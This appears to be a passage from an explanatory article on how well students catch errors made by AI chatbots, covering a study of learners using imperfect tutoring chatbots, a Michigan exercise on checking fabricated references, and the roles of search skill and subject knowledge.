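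Errors did more harm to learners who knew less about statistics beforehand. Many learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which works badly for someone who knows little about the subject or has mistaken beliefs. The paper on this study, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, also reports that undetected errors damaged learners' confidence in their own ability. Tiffany Li, who led the research, suggests introducing the chatbot only after students have learned the basics.

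However, these learners were trying to understand concepts, and a false explanation is harder to check than a false percentage. They also had search tools but no lessons in using them, so the study doesn't show that such lessons would have failed.

Students checking a statistic need mostly search skill to find the Norland report, but comparing it with the chatbot's sentence takes some knowledge of the subject and of statistics, such as the difference between skipping breakfast on three days out of five and never eating it. Judging whether a reference is relevant also requires understanding the topic, and in the Michigan exercise, only 58% of the references that students confirmed as real were relevant to the essay topic. Li, Liu and colleagues' lesson didn't cover how to judge sources, and students submitted about as many irrelevant links after it as before.

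Subject knowledge isn't enough either. The Michigan students were taking advanced chemistry courses and knew which databases to use, but about half still left fabricated references in their essays. They probably lacked time or persistence.

Researchers could better separate the effects of search skills and subject knowledge by teaching some students to search, others the subject, and others both, then having them all check the same mix of true and false figures a few months later. None of these studies did this. Meanwhile, teachers can combine search practice with subject knowledge by having students start with figures on a topic the class has already studied.
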